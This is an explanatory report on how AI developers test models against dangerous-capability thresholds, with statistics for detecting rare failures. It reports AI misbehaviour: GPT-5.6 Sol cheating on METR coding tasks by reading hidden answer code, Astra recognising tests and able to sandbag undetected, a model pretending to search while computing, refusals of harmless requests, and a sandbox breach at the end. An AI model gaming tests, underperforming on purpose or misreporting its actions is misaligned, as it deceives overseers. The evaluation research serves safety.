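A mean is the right quantity when failures happen by accident and the developer knows how often each situation occurs. The freight firm can calculate its expected losses by weighting the error rate for each kind of invoice by how often that kind arrives and how much an error costs. The mean is misleading when someone chooses the situation, or when the weights come from a test that doesn't resemble real use. It can also hide rare disasters, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time might cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.

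Limiting the failure rate in the worst region accounts for an attacker who can choose which region to target, but the result depends on how finely testers divide the tasks. If every prompt counts as a region, nearly any safeguard will have a region where it always fails, and no model could pass. Small samples can also make a region look worse than it is. Suppose a safeguard fails 10 percent of the time in each of 20 regions, and testers make ten attempts in each. The chance that at least one region will show a failure rate of 30 percent or more is about 77 percent. Gans suggests reporting the worst result for each cluster of similar tasks alongside the mean, which avoids judging a system on a single prompt. Testers should then repeat the test in the worst cluster before acting on the result.

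Within a single route, nobody can succeed more often than they pass the hardest necessary step, whether or not the steps are independent. Testers could therefore rule out danger from routes A and C by measuring one step in each. Route B's weakest step is at 65 percent, so they would have to test its other steps too. Measuring only the weakest step is a poor way to confirm danger, because the chance of completing the whole route can be much lower. Route C's weakest step is at 20 percent, but its chance of success is below 1 percent.

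An attacker may not need the model for the weakest step. If a hired expert handles the third step of route A, the chance of completing the route rises from 15 to 98 percent. Repeated tries can have a similar effect, as in the 32-step attack. A limit on the weakest step is safe only if the harm scenario specifies who else could do that step and how many tries the attacker gets.

For a dangerous capability, a developer can combine these measures by ruling out routes based on their weakest step, then applying the limit to the most dangerous route that remains. For a safeguard, the relevant figure is its failure rate in the worst region an attacker can reach.

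## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

To find out how far a model can get on its most dangerous route, developers usually start with automated benchmarks, which are quick and cheap. If the scores are worrying, they move on to longer simulated attacks, expert assessments, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers can often stop testing early. A weak model may need only a comparison with an older one that the developer already considers safe. For a stronger model, testers look for bottlenecks, the difficult steps that now stop most attackers. If the model gets past every bottleneck they can identify, they simulate large parts of the harm scenario.

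### Ruling in and ruling out

A test rules a capability in if the result is good evidence that the model has it, and rules it out if the result is good evidence that the model lacks it. Few tests can do both. A task that is easier than causing the harm is mainly useful for ruling the capability out. A task that is as hard as causing the harm is better for ruling it in, because a model that fails the task might still be able to cause the harm in an easier way.

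| Kind of test | What success can rule in | What failure can rule out | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Skill at the tested tasks, which are mostly easier than the harm | A model close to the threshold, if elicitation was good | Memorised answers raise the score and refusals lower it |
| Long simulated attack | Ability to link many steps without help | That scenario, with those tools and that much time | The simulation lacks defenders or gives the model a head start |
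| Expert-led assessment | Ability to do the real thing at least once | Very little, because experts can try only a few targets | A few successes stand in for a general ability |
| Uplift trial with people | A real benefit to the kind of person tested | Uplift above a certain size, if enough people take part | Too few people succeed in either group |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies decide in advance how big an improvement will trigger closer testing, even for a model that seems far from the threshold. They do this to guard against sudden jumps that benchmarks might miss.

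### The Astra decision

OpenAI used these tests together to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule this out, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It published no scores at the time. On 1 September, after further testing, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the threshold.

A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and the second concerns new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish. Most of the evidence is OpenAI's own figures. Outsiders can't repeat the most important tests because the company is withholding the names of the products Astra broke into until their makers can fix them.

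The benchmark ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to produce a working attack. It earns partial credit for progress and full credit if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. This score is weak evidence for either condition, because the test supplies the flaws that a Critical model would have to find for itself.

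OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 percent on this set and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the launch. On the original set, they had scored 100 and 78.5 percent.

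Memorisation may not explain the whole fall, since the new flaws could be harder or the scoring could be stricter. Astra kept a large lead over Sol on flaws that neither could have memorised, so its improvement was at least partly real. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. This is more relevant to the threshold than the score is, because the first condition requires a model to find and use such flaws.

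The expert-led assessments matched the wording of the threshold most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of widely used products, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours. The specialists then realised that the version it had broken into lacked some of the released product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

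These were real products, and Astra found the flaws itself. But two products are not "many", and an attacker often wouldn't have the source code. OpenAI describes "several" such assessments and reports two successes, but it doesn't say how many targets Astra failed to break, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

Irregular, an outside company, tested Astra on more targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser case, Irregular had switched off one of the main protections.

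Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also rough, since Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard but only 30 percent of those rated Medium. Astra's failure on seven Elite challenges is therefore limited evidence that it can't break well-defended systems.

| Part of the Critical threshold | Best evidence from the September tests | What remains open |
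|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws | Expert assessments, Irregular's challenges and the two flaws found during the new benchmark | Very little |
| "Many" systems | Irregular's 86 solved challenges | None involved a fully hardened target |
| "Hardened" | The browser and the operating system | Only two reported successes |
| "Critical systems" | The same two products, on which many people depend | Whether Astra could do this to industrial equipment |
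| "Without human intervention" | Expert assessments | People set the goal and asked for the second attempt on the browser |
| New attacks from start to finish | Irregular's long simulated operations, where Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 | How new the attacks were, and whether they would work on a defended network |

The evidence for the designation is strong that Astra can find unknown flaws, but weaker that it can do so in many hardened systems. No single test covered the whole threshold, so OpenAI had to combine results from different targets. A company has a reason to understate a dangerous capability, so a finding that works against its own release plans is more believable. But OpenAI was also advertising Astra as the world's most intelligent model, and a record in cybersecurity supports that claim.

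### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, the harm scenario usually involves a person in a laboratory, and testing the model alone leaves that person out. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. On 322 virology questions, for example, it scored 56 percent, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored about 31 percent. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says studies of people in laboratories might eventually change this conclusion.

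One such study exists for older models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, but no instructions or human help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

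The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

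After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a drop of about a quarter in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it, so a developer that had set its threshold at a doubling could not tell from this trial whether the models had crossed it.

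The same problem arises with a limit on the chance of success, which the Carnegie Endowment's example set at 10 percent. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The success rate without AI was 6.6 percent, so the rate with AI would be about 9 percent, with a range from under 5 to over 15 percent. If these tasks were the whole route to a weapon, the models might be on either side of the limit.

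The trial did show that a tenfold uplift is very unlikely for these models and these novices. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average. As with the 32-step cyberattack, a developer that counted only completed attempts would miss this progress.

Hong and colleagues used models available in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so refusals probably don't explain the small effect. The models were chosen partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, so the small effect makes it harder to treat a high score on laboratory questions as proof that a model would help a novice. The result is weak evidence about models released a year later.

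The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. More experienced users might have benefited more. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to find the equipment and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project. The researchers advise against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

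### When tests run out of difficulty

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI retired two of the cyber tests it had used for its High threshold because models had saturated them. OpenAI thinks two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds may also be saturated. A low score on a saturated test could still rule out a capability, but leading models are unlikely to score low.

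Even a new, difficult test can saturate almost immediately. The UK's AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route to a successful attack. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol failed every attempt. Astra then succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12.

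The success rate jumped from zero with Sol to 100 percent with both Astra models, so only the speed and cost of their runs indicated which Astra model was more capable. A successful run typically cost $168 with the newer model and $429 with the older one.

The results came three months after OpenAI's designation, and they support the part of the Critical threshold about complete attacks. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error had given both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. A real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid any security team watching it. AISI plans to test models from both inside and outside the network in the next version.

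Replacing a saturated test brings a different problem, because even if the new test is sound, nobody yet knows which score on it is dangerous. For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI now uses four tests based on experimental data, three of them new. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. OpenAI calls choosing the indicative threshold for the three new tests "difficult", and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

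### Getting the most out of a model

The Frontier Model Forum recommends guarding against weak elicitation by putting in as much effort as a realistic attacker would, testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, and allowing for better methods that outsiders may find within months of a release. Attackers could also combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and testing each model separately would not reveal what the pair could do.

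The way a test counts refusals can determine whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, and an indicative threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, but counting its refusals and partial answers as correct raises the score to 90 percent. The true figure is presumably in between, since Astra might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which accounts for the possibility that an attacker gets around the refusals but may overstate what Astra knows.

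Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned this in its reasoning in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately score badly. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when instructed to. This doesn't mean Astra underperformed in the cyber tests, where its scores were very high. The possibility of underperformance matters more for a model that scores just below a threshold.

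A test result can depend on how the testers score cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test, which used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it found hidden code that described the expected answer.

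| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The middle method produced a very wide interval because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

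If a model cheats on a test, scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. But scoring it as a success can overstate its ability, because finding the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. The better choice depends on the harm scenario. A faked result is useless in AI research, but an intruder in a cyberattack doesn't care whether the model got in by the route the testers had in mind. One of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks gives credit only for using the intended flaw, so it could understate how dangerous a model is.

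METR still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This evidence is reasonable if capability grows steadily, but it protects least against a sudden jump, because a trend can't show that the next model won't depart from it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

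### The "cannot rule out" rule

The rule OpenAI applied to Astra requires evidence that a model is below a threshold. Applied strictly, it would have put Sol at Critical for self-improvement, because METR's time-horizon results alone could not rule out very high ability.

The main argument for the rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. In an invented example, releasing a Critical model with ordinary safeguards would cause $5 billion in damage on average, and stronger safeguards would cost $100 million in delays and lost business. The stronger safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is Critical is above 2 percent. A developer that waited until it was more than 50 percent sure would accept far too much risk.

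The rule also gives a developer time to prepare. OpenAI began tightening security around Astra on 7 August, before it had finished testing. By the time it confirmed the designation 25 days later, it had restricted the model's network access and extended its monitoring. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have started that work in September and had to finish within two days or delay the release. The extra time is especially valuable when a capability appears suddenly, because the developer may have had no earlier warning.

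Delays and safeguards also hinder people with legitimate uses. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Security professionals often build a harmless demonstration of an attack to confirm that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for such demonstrations under its normal safeguards, compared with 92 percent for users with special access. In biology, where its High rating is only a precaution, Astra refused about 2 percent of harmless requests, twice as many as Sol.

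The precaution is easier to justify for cybersecurity, where later tests supported it, than for biology, where the best trial of older models found little or no uplift. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests could also make people distrust the results and ignore a warning when the danger is real.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also needs a numerical cutoff. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, because no test can reduce the chance of a hidden ability to zero. In the invented example, the right cutoff was 2 percent, but it would be 20 percent if the expected damage were $500 million. OpenAI gave no such figure in its August announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt was enough to trigger the rule, or whether the company would apply it the same way to its next model.

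## How much testing it takes to find a rare failure

A developer that wants to rule out a failure needs to know how many tests in a row the system must pass. If testers choose inputs at random from ordinary use, a simple formula gives the number, which for rare failures is often more than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of requests, and testers try n requests chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, they look for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

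(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. If they see one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.47 percent.

This means that if the failure rate were above 0.3 percent, the tests would have produced at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. That is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.3 percent.

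The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous ability that a model shows only occasionally. A model that completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. Testers might then wrongly conclude that it can't carry out the attack.

The rule assumes that the test inputs resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, that testers recognise every failure, and that the tests are independent. Tests of language models often aren't independent. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the testers have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependence between tests by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous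 one failed.

### The chance of missing a failing region

The same formula gives the chance of missing a local failure. If a system always fails in a region that contains a fraction q of inputs, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Region's share of inputs | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Tests needed to cut that chance to 5% | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
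| 1 in 100 | Under 0.01% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

A failure that affects 1 in 10,000 prompts would probably not show up in a test of 1,000 prompts, but users who sent a million prompts on the first day would hit it about 100 times. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "black swans" for inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically and are too rare for testers to sample but common enough to turn up in use.

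Marking the answers is also a problem at this scale. A failure region covering 1 in 10,000 inputs would produce about three failures in 30,000 tests. An automated judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would add 30 false alarms for people to sort through. A judge that misses half of the real failures would double the number of tests needed.

These rates describe ordinary users, not an attacker who sends every request to the region.

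### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers encountered this limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that critical software was reliable enough. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the question was prompted by a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining it with tests would help but not solve the problem.

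In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected two ways around it. One was to extrapolate from how quickly programmers find and fix faults, which still requires too much testing. The other was to run several separately written versions of a program and assume that they fail independently. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and were independent, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. If they shared one failure in 1,000, they would fail together once in 100 million hours. No practical experiment could tell these cases apart. A developer who multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter also assumes independence, which fails if the same jailbreak works against both.

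Aviation became very safe despite all this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 as 0.11 per million flights. But that figure comes from aircraft already carrying passengers, and an unreleased model has no such record of use.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same arithmetic for driverless cars in 2016, as summarised in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover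 that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for some deaths during the test.

Running a prompt costs much less than driving a mile, so a large developer can easily run 30,000 short ones. Long tasks, like driving, are harder to test at that scale. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, and 30,000 such runs would take 99 years if done one after another.

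### Searching for failures

Testers can find a failure much sooner if they look for it. In red teaming, people or other models try requests that seem likely to cause a failure, then vary the ones that come closest. This depends on testers looking for the right kind of failure and on variations on near misses leading to real failures.

A search for failures doesn't measure how common they are. If testers try 2,000 prompts and 40 work, the 2 percent success rate depends on the testers' skill, and better testers would have got a higher rate from the same model. The 40 prompts might come from a region of inputs that users reach every hour or one they would never reach by accident. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an automated search can also miss a behaviour entirely, because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before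 finding the worst one.

Not having a failure rate matters less when the concern is an attacker, because the attacker will also be searching for failures. But finding no jailbreak is reassuring only if the testers searched about as hard as attackers will. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than a developer's evaluators did.

### Splitting inputs into groups

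Testers who suspect a particular weakness can sample more heavily where they expect it and still estimate the overall failure rate. They divide inputs into groups, test each group, and weight its failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose 1 percent of requests mix two languages, and a system fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, all of them mixed-language. It then fails on 1 in 100 mixed-language requests, so 300 random tests of that group have a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. Random testing of all requests would need 30,000 tests for the same chance.

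The saving depends on guessing correctly which property matters. If the region lies elsewhere, the 300 tests will miss it. Even if the guess is right, a clean result only limits how much mixed-language requests add to the overall failure rate, to at most 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000. The other 99 percent of requests would still need about 30,000 tests to get a similar limit. Grouping is therefore better for finding a suspected failure than for ruling out failures in general.

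### Counting evidence from before the tests

The rule of three does not use what testers knew beforehand. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each failure rate is, and updates it after each result. With few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an optimistic prior could make a dangerous system look safe.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk by asking for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, an assessor states only how confident they are that the failure rate already meets a goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim the assessor wants to make, which is that the rate is below some limit p. For a run without failures, the least favourable prior puts the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, where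 an unacceptable system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean tests:

odds that the claim is true = odds beforehand × e^((p − ε) × n)

For the driverless cars, p is the human fatality rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the cars meet the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires roughly doubling those odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million such miles, well above the 275 million from RAND's method.

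The formula gives similar savings for an AI safeguard. Suppose a developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 and is 90 percent confident before testing that it is below 1 in a million. About 7,500 tests without a failure would be enough, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the developer were only 10 percent confident before testing, about 52,000 would be needed.

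The hard part is justifying the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could come from a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop and doesn't rely on machine learning, because engineers can check it by conventional methods. They can't check a language model's refusals that way, although they might be able to check a fixed block on network access. The researchers say that finding strong enough grounds for confidence in driverless cars is still unsolved. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, no matter how many tests the system passes without a failure.

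Updating the system creates another difficulty, because the old tests were run on a different version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that carry over some evidence from before a change, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption can be wrong for AI, as it was for the small networks that lost a skill after one training step.

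### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether a model failed discards information about how close it came to failing. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, recover some of this information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that sending the query once produces the unwanted behaviour. A model might comply with a request only once in 10,000 tries and refuse the rest. The test gives a probability for that request even if nobody has seen the model comply.

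The queries with the highest failure probabilities cause much of the risk, and a larger deployment will contain more extreme ones. To forecast these extremes, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more queries. The method is based on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution.

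The value of −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the forecast is that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
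| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating up to 100,000 queries for each. Using Claude models from 2024, they took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when it used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Its average error was still about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

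Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same information. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers. In some cases, no test query produced the harmful information more than half the time but a later query did, and the forecast predicted that in 75 percent of those cases.

Many queries that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

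The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones, and the researchers did not study what happens when they don't. Even when this assumption holds, the forecast can miss a local failure. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses an odd format that the model always obeys. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of not including the format, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. In the example above, the forecast for 100,000 queries would then still be 1 in 60, although the worst of them would almost certainly cause a failure every time. Extrapolation is useful when the worst queries are more extreme versions of the ones tested, but it can't reveal a failure with a separate cause that is absent from the sample.

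### Methods from 2026

If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, estimating that chance by sampling the model directly takes tens of thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only about 500. It alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and then corrects for the change. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, and its estimate could miss kinds of harmful answer that the original model gives but the altered one rarely does.

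Their brute-force comparison shows how misleading a single answer per request can be. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. An automated judge marked the answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of 63 percent at 10,000 answers per request. Olmo's much lower result suggests that the judge made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers.

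Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another. Like Jones and colleagues, they used extreme value theory to forecast the risk from unseen queries, so even with better measurements, the forecast can still miss a region that nobody sampled.

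*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for rare failures and estimates how often they occur. It generates prompts at random, keeps those with the worst results, and varies them, discarding any variation whose result is less severe than the cutoff for that round. It then repeats the process with a higher cutoff. If each round keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive four rounds represent about 1 in 10,000 of the original distribution. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long answers.

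The resulting rate applies only to the artificial prompts, which the researchers build from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against treating it as the rate in real use. The search also relies on bad results getting worse gradually. Answers can get longer gradually, but in a region where the model switches abruptly from refusing to complying, the search might have no gradual change to follow.

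OpenAI has the real conversations that outside researchers lack. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The model seldom seems to identify these conversations as tests. A detector classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of conversations from traditional tests.

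Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. Their predictions were closer than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 11 of the full 20. The worst prediction was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame most of this error on differences between the simulation and the live system.

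Realistic inputs also don't make a rare failure easier to sample. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent, the same as the chance that 1,000 random tests miss a failure region covering 1 in 10,000 inputs. They suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour seems likely and then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this, as testers do with groups of inputs. But if a new model has abilities or tools that its predecessors lacked, old conversations may not contain the inputs that would make it fail.

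## Checking thresholds against incidents

A real incident can expose a failure that nobody thought to simulate. It can also be evidence that a capability threshold is in the wrong place, depending on which side of the threshold the model was on and which safeguards were running. The table assumes that the developer applies stronger safeguards to every model above the threshold.

| | Model below the threshold | Model above the threshold |
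|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Strong evidence that the threshold is too high or the test underrated the model | Evidence that the safeguards failed |
| No serious harm | Weak evidence that the threshold is low enough | Almost no evidence about the threshold |

Serious harm from a model below the threshold is stronger evidence about whether the threshold is low enough than many years without harm. In an invented example, a developer is 80 percent confident that its threshold is low enough. If the developer is right, a model just below the threshold has a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm in a year. If the threshold is too high, the chance is 20 percent. A year without harm should raise the developer's confidence only to 83 percent, while a single case of serious harm should cut it to 17 percent. Even the small increase applies only to models like this one, because a slightly stronger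 model could be far more dangerous if the risk rises suddenly.

To find out whether the threshold or the test was wrong, the developer can retest the model with the same tools, time and effort used in the incident. If the model now scores above the threshold, the original test was too weak. If it still scores below, the threshold is too high.

### How safeguards hide the evidence

Above the threshold, a record without serious harm is weak evidence about whether the threshold was needed, because the developer has added safeguards to prevent that harm. Suppose a model would have a 50 percent chance of causing serious harm in a year without safeguards, and a 1 percent chance with them. With safeguards, it would have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without causing serious harm. A model that was harmless even without safeguards would have the same clean record, so the record would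 barely help to decide between a company that credits its safeguards and a critic who says the danger was imaginary.

Blocked attempts provide some of the missing evidence. They show that people are trying to misuse the model, but not whether the attempts would have worked. A similar model that another company released with weaker safeguards would provide better evidence, if it attracted the same kinds of users.

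The most direct method is to turn off the safeguards and see what the model can do. Testers routinely do this to measure capability, relying on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to prevent damage. If the sandbox fails, the test itself can cause an incident, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring the cyber abilities of two models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had rated High but not Critical. The other was a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was responsible for most of what followed, and the company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate.

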